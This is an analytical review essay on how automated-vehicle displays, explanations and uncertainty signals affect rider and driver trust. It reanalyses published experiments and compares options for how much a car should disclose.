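| | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Busy city centre | Calm town |
| Planned path | Arrows drawn by hand | Line computed by a planner |
| Other layers tested | Detected objects and predictions | Predictions for vehicles |
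| Average age | 26 | 36 |
| Trust without the path | 3.54 | 3.41 |
| Trust with the path | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| Change, with approximate 95% interval | −0.43 (−0.69 to −0.17) | +0.30 (+0.06 to +0.54) |

The intervals in the last row are calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes. They don't overlap, so random variation between groups is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. If the path had the same true effect in both experiments, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 10,000.

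But both effects are fairly small. The trust score is the average of two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". A rise of 0.30 is equivalent to three people in ten moving up one point on both statements while everyone else's answers stay the same. In 2023, the overall test of the four groups was not significant for trust (p = 0.09). The effect appeared only when the researchers compared everyone who saw the path with everyone who didn't.

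Both experiments also involved many comparisons. The 2022 paper reports about 30 ratings, and the three layers have seven possible effects on each: three from the separate layers and four from their combinations. That makes about 210 tests, of which around 10 would be significant at the 5% level even if the display had no effect. The 2023 experiment had about 45 such tests, so about two would be significant by chance.

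Both trust results would remain statistically significant after a correction for the tests on trust alone, but not after a strict correction for every test in each paper. The narrower correction seems fairer, since trust was a main subject of both papers. Several effects of showing predictions in the 2022 study, including the increase in clutter and the fall in belief that the car recognises pedestrians, would remain significant even after the strictest correction, so they are more secure than either result for the planned path.

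How the researchers made the paths may be one reason for the reversal. Hand-drawn arrows might not have matched the car's movement closely, and viewers may have taken a mismatch for poor planning. But the computed path didn't control the car either, since a person drove while the car recorded data and the researchers ran the planner afterwards. They believe the planned path differed only slightly from the actual drive, and no participant mentioned any differences.

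The type of street may matter more. A path running straight ahead could look reckless where people keep stepping into the road, while in a quiet town little conflicts with it. Colley and colleagues mention the contrast between busy and calm streets, but only to explain why their results differ from the 2021 results for coloured pixels. They don't discuss the opposite result from 2022.

Their experiment on line styles is some evidence against this explanation. Showing planned paths on a busy simulated street did not significantly reduce trust, but the groups were small and every line shown was accurate.

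The other layers may also have affected the results. Half the people who saw the path in 2022 also saw circles above pedestrians, and half saw flickering colours. In 2023, the only other layer was a line for each vehicle's predicted trajectory. These predictions didn't increase mental workload, and they raised the steering rating from 5.51 to 5.93, whereas predictions had lowered it in 2022. This suggests that the circles above pedestrians, rather than the vehicle trajectories, caused much of the trouble in 2022.

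Researchers could test whether the street setting matters by showing the same computed path in a busy city centre and a calm town, each with a comparison group that sees no path. With about 230 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a reversal as large as the one between the two experiments. Until someone does this, designers have no good basis for assuming that showing a planned path will raise or lower trust.

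### Where the summaries differ from the results

Colley and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that showing other vehicles' predicted trajectories improved perceived safety, but in the results section they report no significant difference in perceived safety. The result closest to significance (p = 0.05) was for showing the car's own planned path, not the predictions.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) also gets the 2022 result backwards, stating that the experiment found higher trust with the planned path. Anyone who relied on this summary would think the 2022 and 2023 experiments agreed. Two of the paper's four authors worked on the 2022 experiment.

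### Repeated rides

Commuters and regular taxi users see the same display many times, whereas a single video captures only a first impression. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch six videos of eight-minute drives through Ulm over three days, one each morning and one each evening. The videos had coloured objects and symbols for what pedestrians were likely to do. They left out the planned path because the researchers lacked the GPS or lidar data that planning often requires.

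Average trust, out of 5, rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Mental workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly. In their abstract, the researchers also mention higher ratings in the evening, but the difference in trust was tiny (3.73 against 3.69).

Everyone in the experiment saw the display, so the experiment can't show whether the display caused the rise in trust. Viewers also watched 48 minutes of smooth driving, which could have increased their trust even without the display. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days, so familiarity doesn't always increase trust. But that study had different rides and different people, so it can't replace a comparison group.

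Trust rose even though people kept noticing mistakes. Ten of the 25 people who left written comments complained about incorrect graphics. The display had marked a statue as a person and missed several people at a bus stop. Symbols above pedestrians flickered between states, and one viewer reported headaches. The ratings fit two explanations. People may have learned from the mistakes that the car was imperfect but good enough, or they may have learned to ignore the display because the car always arrived safely.

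Some people asked to see where the car was going and when it would turn or brake. People can want information that makes them trust a car less, so these requests are consistent with the lower trust in the 2022 experiment.

### Rides on real roads

Two groups ran experiments on the road in 2023. Kim and colleagues studied which explanations to give and when in *What and When to Explain?*. Flohr and colleagues tested a windscreen display of detected objects in *Prototyping Autonomous Vehicle Windshields with AR and Real-Time Object Detection Visualization*, with a person secretly doing the work of the automation. According to Colley and colleagues, both studies confirmed that showing detected objects and the planned path is important for maintaining appropriate trust and can make the ride more useful and pleasant.

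These settings are valuable because riders feel the braking and share the road with real traffic. But the summary comes from the same 2026 paper that reverses the 2022 result. To justify calling riders' trust "appropriate", the researchers would have to compare that trust with what the car could actually do. Showing that riders liked the display, or trusted the car more with it, would not be enough.

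### Displays adjusted to each person

If some people feel safer with a detailed display and others with none, no single design will suit everyone. In 2025, Jansen, Colley and colleagues introduced *OptiCarVis*, a method for adjusting the display to each viewer. Colley and colleagues describe how it works in a 2026 paper and test it over three days.

The method controls 16 settings. Some show or hide parts of the display, such as the coloured objects, the predicted trajectories and the planned path. Others change a part's size or transparency. A person watches a 33-second simulated ride with one combination of settings, then rates trust, perceived safety, mental workload, appearance and several other qualities.

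Each person took 15 short rides, starting from random settings, and rated the combinations of layers they saw. From these ratings, an algorithm estimated how the person would rate combinations they hadn't seen and picked a promising one for the next ride. An extra layer might make the car easier to understand but take more effort to watch, so the algorithm looked for combinations in which no rating could improve without another getting worse.

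The 2026 experiment had 74 participants. Some began with random display settings, some with a design averaged from the choices of eight experts, and some with a design they had made themselves. Others saw no display. After the first day, the researchers randomly divided everyone who had a display into two groups. People in one group kept their designs for the next two days, while the algorithm continued to adjust the other group's designs once a day.

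In the group with continued adjustments, trust rose over the three days from 4.3 to 4.5 and then 4.7 out of 5, and mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. Colley and colleagues report significantly higher trust in this group than in the group with fixed designs, but that comparison averages all three days, including the first, before the groups were treated differently. In a fairer test of whether the groups diverged after the first day, they did for workload and perceived safety, but the evidence for trust fell short of significance (p of about 0.08).

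Even the clearer gains may have come from people enjoying a display that responded to their ratings, rather than from better settings. The algorithm made only two more adjustments after the first day, yet usefulness ratings over the three days averaged 6.29 out of 7 with continued adjustments and 4.93 without. People with continued adjustments also reported a stronger sense of control, though only about 15 people answered that question completely. A future experiment could test this explanation by giving some people random changes and telling them the changes were based on their ratings.

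People trusted designs that began with random settings more than the experts' averaged design. This is some evidence for personalising displays, although each starting method was tested with only about a dozen people. Averaging eight experts' settings may also have produced a poor design that none of them would have chosen. The researchers didn't compare the personalised displays with the no-display group over the three days, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the adjusted displays were still better than no display by the end.

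A more basic problem is that the algorithm selects settings that increase trust, whether or not the car is trustworthy. For example, a car might often fail to detect cyclists, and the coloured objects would make this obvious. If people responded with lower trust ratings, the algorithm would tend to fade the colours or turn them off, hiding the information that Lee and See wanted designers to reveal.

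Letting riders choose between more and less detail, as Waymo's Calm Mode does, avoids part of this problem because no algorithm pushes them towards higher trust. Riders could still turn off something they ought to see, but in a driverless car they have no duty to watch for it.

### What ratings after a video can measure

Most of these experiments asked people to watch a video and fill in a questionnaire. This is a good way to compare designs. Everyone can see the same drive, so if researchers assign the displays at random, a large difference in ratings probably comes from the display. Online recruitment also makes it affordable to test hundreds of people. The method works well for finding out whether a display is cluttered, tiring or confusing at first sight.

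The results can carry over to real cars to some extent. Colley and colleagues cite a study that compared a monitor, a simulator and a real vehicle at a junction with crossing pedestrians. The monitor reproduced most but not all of the effects.

Trust is harder to measure when people watch from home, because they aren't vulnerable to the car's mistakes. Someone might rate their trust at 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire and still grip the door handle at the first junction in a real car.

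In the 2022 and 2023 studies, the researchers also told viewers to follow the whole journey attentively, and the graphics appeared directly over the street. A taxi rider may instead glance at a cabin screen for a second or two. The extra workload from predictions might matter less to a rider who can look away, but that rider might also miss the prediction that explains why the car is braking.

Researchers could measure situation awareness better without leaving the laboratory. They could stop the video unexpectedly, blank the screen, and ask viewers where the cyclist was and what the car was about to do. If a display made viewers more confident but didn't help them answer more questions correctly, it would have given them only a feeling of understanding.

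To find out whether a display calibrates trust, researchers also need to vary how well the car performs. Colley and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that a real test would have to define the automation's capability and compare different levels of it. One group could watch a car that detects nearly every pedestrian and another could watch a car that misses one in ten, each with and without the display. If the display raised trust by 0.3 in both cars, it would have made people more trusting but no better at telling a good car from a bad one.

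## Errors, uncertainty and misplaced trust

Suppose researchers want to test whether a display calibrates trust. They build a good car and a poor one, and ask each person to rate their trust in one of them from 1 to 5. These invented results show how two kinds of display could affect the ratings.

| | Good car | Poor car | Average | Gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
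| Display that only reassures | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Display that informs | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

An experiment with only the good car would find the two displays equally successful. One that averaged over both cars would prefer the display that only reassures. The useful quantity is how much the display widens the gap:

(D_good − D_poor) − (N_good − N_poor)

where D is trust with the display and N is trust without it. The result is 0 for the reassuring display and 0.8 for the informative one.

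A wide gap between people's trust in the two cars doesn't prove that their trust is calibrated. It shows that they distinguish between levels of ability, which Lee and See call resolution, but they could still overtrust both cars. Trust ratings can't show whether they do, because a score of 3.8 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate. Researchers could instead show people 100 situations and ask whether the car will cope with each one. If people expect it to cope with 95 and it copes with 80, they overtrust it by 15 percentage points.

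Cost may be one reason why this test is rare. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.95, an experiment needs about 315 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a display raises trust by 0.3. It needs about 1,260 to detect that the display widens the gap by 0.3, if each person sees only one car and one display. It needs fewer if each person experiences cars with different levels of ability.

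### Trust in a car driving through fog

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested the simpler design with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway while visibility varied between four levels, from about 1,000 m down to 91 m. Only one of the two groups saw a stylised heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Everyone did a visual search task on a tablet until the automation failed. This happened once, and a warning gave them seven seconds to avoid a collision.

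The heartbeat display helped people adjust their trust to the conditions, and they took over more safely. They also adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the search task.

This is some of the best evidence that a display can calibrate trust, although the task was fairly easy. The displayed heart rate followed the fog exactly, whereas a real car has to estimate its own uncertainty and may be confident when it is wrong. People could also see the fog. Dirt on a lidar sensor would be a harder test, because only the display could reveal it.

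*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) examines how feelings such as anxiety affect trust in cars that drive with and without errors, but not what a display adds.

### A face that raised trust and bars that lowered it

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, also varied the display and the automation's reliability. Drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove, and some saw a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations. When the automation failed, those drivers kept a greater time to collision than the others. They also trusted the automation more, even though they knew more about its fallibility.

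In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested a row of seven bars that showed how reliable the automation was at that moment. The display lowered trust, according to the research review in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024). But Kunze and colleagues point out that drivers with the bars took over faster than those without, despite looking away from the road for longer.

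Both displays therefore helped drivers respond to failures, but the face increased trust while the bars reduced it. Judging the displays by trust alone would miss the benefit of the bars.

The difference may come from when each display appeared. The face came up only in unclear situations, so drivers could take its absence to mean that all was well. The bars were always visible, which reminded drivers that the automation had limits. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different simulators, drivers and automation.

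Drivers in Helldin's study trusted the car less but looked away more. They may have rated the automation lower overall while feeling better able to choose when to look away. That would be close to calibrated trust if the bars were accurate.

Quantifying the uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Jansen and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which a display showed the car's confidence about pedestrian crossings as a bar or a percentage. Both versions lowered trust and made interactions take longer.

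### Wrong reasons for good driving

A self-driving car can give a wrong explanation for correct driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested this with 232 people, who watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each drive had three versions, all with the same correct driving but different spoken and written explanations. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it mentioned the pedestrian in the accurate version, gave a cyclist as the reason for braking in the second, and announced in the third that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

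The first three rows of the table are average ratings from 0 to 10.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving was 45% lower in the last column than in the first, although the driving was the same. Confidence was about half a point lower when the announced action would have caused an accident than when it would have been harmless.

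The experiment's design probably exaggerates these effects. Participants saw each drive three times with different explanations, which made the mistakes easy to spot, and two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

A company could still take the results as a reason to show riders less, since a harmless error on the screen can look like an error in the driving. Whether riders are right to lose confidence depends on the source of the error. If a separate language model wrote "cyclist" while the planner used the correct class, the mistake reveals little about the driving. If the planner also used the wrong class, riders have reason for concern, because the error could affect the car's predictions. Hiding the label would protect the company's reputation in both cases,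 but in the second it would also hide a real weakness.

### What vague explanations hide

Vague wording avoids many visible mistakes, because "road user" is correct for both a pedestrian and a cyclist. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested such wording with 39 people, who each took three virtual-reality rides of about four to five minutes. On one ride, a voice explained the car's actions in vague terms. On the other two, it gave specific explanations, with 1 of 22 wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 wrong on the other. For example, the voice called a car a van and described a green traffic light as switched off. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

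The first three rows of the table use scales from 1 to 7. The last row is the average number of times people pressed a button to signal that they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

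Frequent errors clearly made people more anxious. People felt almost equally safe and equally anxious on the ride with vague explanations and the mostly accurate one. Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but their figures don't support this. People wanted to take control significantly more on the ride with frequent errors than on the vague ride, but not significantly more than on the mostly accurate one.

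More seriously, vague explanations don't help riders calibrate their trust, because they would sound the same however often the car misidentified things. Specific explanations would let an attentive rider distinguish a car that rarely makes such errors from one that often does within one ride. If a car gets each label wrong half the time, the chance of hearing no more than one error in 22 explanations is below 1 in 100,000. One participant felt less anxious with general terms because the vehicle seemed to have "a better understanding" of its surroundings, but the vague wording had only kept riders from hearing its errors.

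Riders on the error-filled ride correctly concluded that the car often misidentified things, but it is harder to judge whether they were right to feel less safe. The researchers made sure that no error affected the driving, but riders couldn't know that, and a similar error on another street might matter.

### Noticing mistakes without losing trust

Visual errors don't always have this effect. In the first of their two 2024 experiments, Jansen and colleagues showed 76 people the video of central Ulm from the 2022 experiment, once with all three layers and once with none. Trust was 3.22 out of 5 with the layers and 3.07 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

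For the second experiment, 22 people uploaded traffic videos they thought would be difficult for a self-driving car. Neural networks then marked the objects and predicted whether pedestrians would cross. The viewers found many mistakes, including posts marked as pedestrians, rubbish containers marked as cars, and pictures of people on a passing bus marked as real people. One viewer found the number of false pedestrians "shocking". Yet average trust was 3.09 with the markings and 3.11 without.

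People did become more critical of one ability, sign recognition. Their belief that the car recognised every sign fell from 5.14 to 3.68 out of 7, which was reasonable because the display had visibly missed some. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for such separate judgements of a system's parts.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that overall trust didn't change because it already matched what the car could do. But they had no measure of what the car could do, and viewers may have discounted the mistakes. Viewers also rated the car's steering higher with the markings (5.73, compared with 5.23), although humans were driving and some of the videos were filmed by people on foot. With such a small sample, that difference may be due to chance.

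### Explaining what the situation means

In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) compared explanations based on the three levels of situation awareness. They asked 340 people to watch six short simulated drives with unexpected manoeuvres. In one, the car stopped abruptly for someone hidden behind a bus. The simplest explanation reported a running pedestrian. A fuller one added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the fullest also gave a 90% risk of hitting them. Some people only read the explanations, some also heard them, and a control group got none.

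The middle explanation, which covered what the situation meant, led to the most trust. Its advantage over naming the object, adding the forecast or explaining nothing was statistically significant but small, and the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. The middle explanation also led to a higher mental workload than naming the object or explaining nothing, perhaps because people were working out what it meant.

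The result doesn't show that forecasts reduce trust, because people who saw the forecast also had to read the other two explanations, and a 90% risk of hitting someone is alarming. People might have responded better to "Waiting for the pedestrian to cross", which is also a forecast.

Avetisyan and colleagues also paused each video and asked participants what was in front of the car, what it meant and what could happen next. Participants answered better with any of the three kinds of explanation than with none, but the three kinds didn't differ significantly. The middle explanation therefore led to more trust than naming the object did, but not to measurably more knowledge. Since no group saw a less capable car, the explanation might have raised trust in a bad car too.

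### What a rider can do with a warning

A rider in a driverless car can't respond to an uncertainty signal by taking over, as a driver could. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* that showing uncertainty is therefore not viable for people with disabilities. The same reasoning applies to any rider in a car without controls.

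Warning riders in the last second before danger is hard to justify, because they can do little except worry. Information is more useful when it arrives early enough to act on. Someone who learns before a trip that fog may cause long stops can leave earlier or take a train. On arrival, a rider who sees on the screen that a cyclist is approaching can wait before opening the door.

Danger may also change how people react to explanations. Jansen and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues in which trust in low-risk situations was highest with an explanation that clearly linked the event to the car's action, while trust in high-risk situations was highest with no explanation. That could be a reason to delay the explanation until the danger has passed, although higher trust during a dangerous moment isn't necessarily better.

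Even accurate information can increase mental workload. In Jansen and colleagues' first experiment, showing all three layers raised the visual clutter rating from 1.95 to 3.99 and raised mental workload from 9.54 to 12.03 out of 20. In the second experiment, clutter rose less, from 1.27 to 2.18, and workload did not change significantly. The second display left out the planned path and other vehicles' trajectories. This suggests that showing fewer layers helps, but the two experiments also used different participants and videos.

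People also differ in what they find stressful. One viewer of the full display constantly felt that the car was about to hit someone. Another found the information overwhelming but "less anxiety-inducing than not knowing".

Designers can also reduce the effort by moving information away from the main screen. Kunze and colleagues later tried a vibrating seat and a light strip at the edge of the driver's vision. Omeiza and colleagues report that this reduced workload and improved takeovers. A rider's display could use a similar light to show that the car is waiting on purpose.

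### Reassurance without information

People may find an explanation comforting whatever it contains. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier report on the same 39 people. It justifies leaving out a ride without explanations by citing research in which even placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, had positive effects. If that also holds for cars, a polished screen could raise trust even if it shows passengers nothing useful.

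Researchers could test whether a display's graphics alone make riders trust the car by showing them a decoy, such as an attractive street animation unrelated to what the car has detected. If riders trust the car as much with the decoy as with the real display, the trust probably comes from the graphics. Riders who noticed that the decoy didn't match the street would be using the screen to check the car, which they must do if a display is to help them judge how much to trust it.

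Riders can check whether the display is accurate only if it shows something they can compare with the road. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Woide and colleagues in which information about the system did not help build trust when people couldn't verify it. Riders can compare a pedestrian drawn on the screen with the person they see outside, but they can't verify a general message that all systems are working.

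To avoid giving empty reassurance, the display should look bad when the software performs badly. Adding generic pedestrians to make the street look lively could hide the gaps where the software missed real people, and those gaps are the most useful evidence on the screen.

### Drivers who stop watching

For supervised cars, a good display could be more dangerous than a poor one, because a driver who sees the car correctly mark every pedestrian for a month may stop looking for them. Uncertainty signals could bring the driver's attention back, as the heartbeat signal did in the fog, but their absence implies that it is safe to look away.

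Suppose a supervised car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 km, and the uncertainty signal comes on before nine out of ten of these events. A driver who looked up only for the signal would miss one event every 10,000 km, which is about how far the average participant in Kunze and colleagues' experiment drove in a year.

In the experiments with the heartbeat, the face and the bars, drivers could do something else while the car drove. Drivers of today's supervised cars must watch the road continuously, so a display that helps people look away safely for longer solves a different problem. Drivers with Helldin's bars took over faster despite looking away more, but the bars were designed to help with takeovers. A detailed drawing of the street gives drivers another reason to look at the screen and may not show them when to look back at the road.

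### Riders who cannot see the screen

People who can't drive because of poor sight are among those with the most to gain from driverless cars, but most rider displays depend on sight. Colley and colleagues tested spoken information with 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Each person experienced three six-minute videos of the same ride, with the same high-contrast dashboard but different amounts of sound.

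The lowest level had only safety-related sounds, such as signals at the start and end of the trip. The medium level added the car's manoeuvres and route updates, such as a one-minute delay from roadworks. The highest level also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination, including which side was clear for getting out.

Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the least information, 3.97 with the medium level and 3.94 with the most. The first increase was significant, but trust did not rise further at the highest level. Visually impaired people rated the highest level slightly less useful in practice than the medium level. This group had only 12 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

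Participants also had very different needs, which the average doesn't show. One visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing information, while a blind participant valued the description of the destination and wanted much more, such as the car's current speed and how much of the journey was complete. The group ranged from people with moderate impairments to people who were blind, so only some could use the dashboard.

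A missing sound can raise the same doubt as a missing box on a screen. A sighted participant worried that if no sound came promptly when a pedestrian appeared, the car might not have detected that person. Announcing every pedestrian would prevent this worry but would be unbearable on a busy street. The car could announce only the people who affect its plan, as long as riders know it does this.

The experiment shows that spoken information can raise trust among people who can't use screens. It didn't vary how well the car drove, and the announcements were always right, so it is still unclear whether spoken information can help these people recognise a car that drives badly. Accurate announcements matter even more for blind riders because they can't check "stopping for a pedestrian" by looking out of the window.

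### Four ways to decide how much to show

A car may slow down correctly for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, even though its software has labelled the pedestrian a cyclist. How much the company discloses determines what the rider could learn.

| Option | What the rider gets | Faults it could reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Labelled boxes, all predicted trajectories and the planned path | Missed objects, wrong classes and poor predictions | Clutter, and many harmless errors to worry about |
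| Simplified view | A plain figure and the planned path | Missed objects | No sign of the wrong class |
| Plan and reason | "Slowing for a cyclist" | Wrong reasons | No message if the car fails to react |
| Information on request | Trip details until the rider asks for more | Whatever the rider asks about | Overtrusting riders may never ask |

Showing riders everything the car detects, predicts and plans gives them the best chance of discovering the car's weaknesses, but few would notice them, because they would have to spot one wrong label in a display of a crowded street during a short glance. The full view makes more sense for engineers and for curious riders who choose to open it.

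The simplified view and the message giving the car's plan and reason reveal different faults. If the software missed a pedestrian and the car drove on, there would be no message because there would be no manoeuvre to explain, but the pedestrian would be noticeably missing from the simplified view. If the car stopped for a pedestrian who wasn't there, the message "slowing for a pedestrian" on an empty road would expose the mistake more clearly than a small figure on the screen.

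Kaufman and colleagues found that wrong reasons badly damaged confidence, so a reason is riskier when it is the only thing on the screen. It has to come from the result that the planner used, and its wording should be as specific as the car's decision. If the planner treats pedestrians and cyclists alike in a scene, "someone crossing" is accurate and specific enough. But if it predicts different movements for them, that wording could hide a relevant error, such as mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian.

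People's preferences are an imperfect guide to how much a car should explain. Kaufman and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers performed more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. Riders don't have to drive, so this preference may be a better guide for self-driving taxis than for cars that a driver supervises.

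For riders, a simplified view with a short reason seems the most promising default, with more detail on request. This judgement draws on separate experiments, none of which compared all four options.

Riders usually wonder about a sudden stop after it has happened, when a pedestrian who caused it may already have gone. To explain the stop on request, the car would need to store the objects, path and reason from that moment and replay them, because an explanation generated when the rider asks would describe a street that had since changed.
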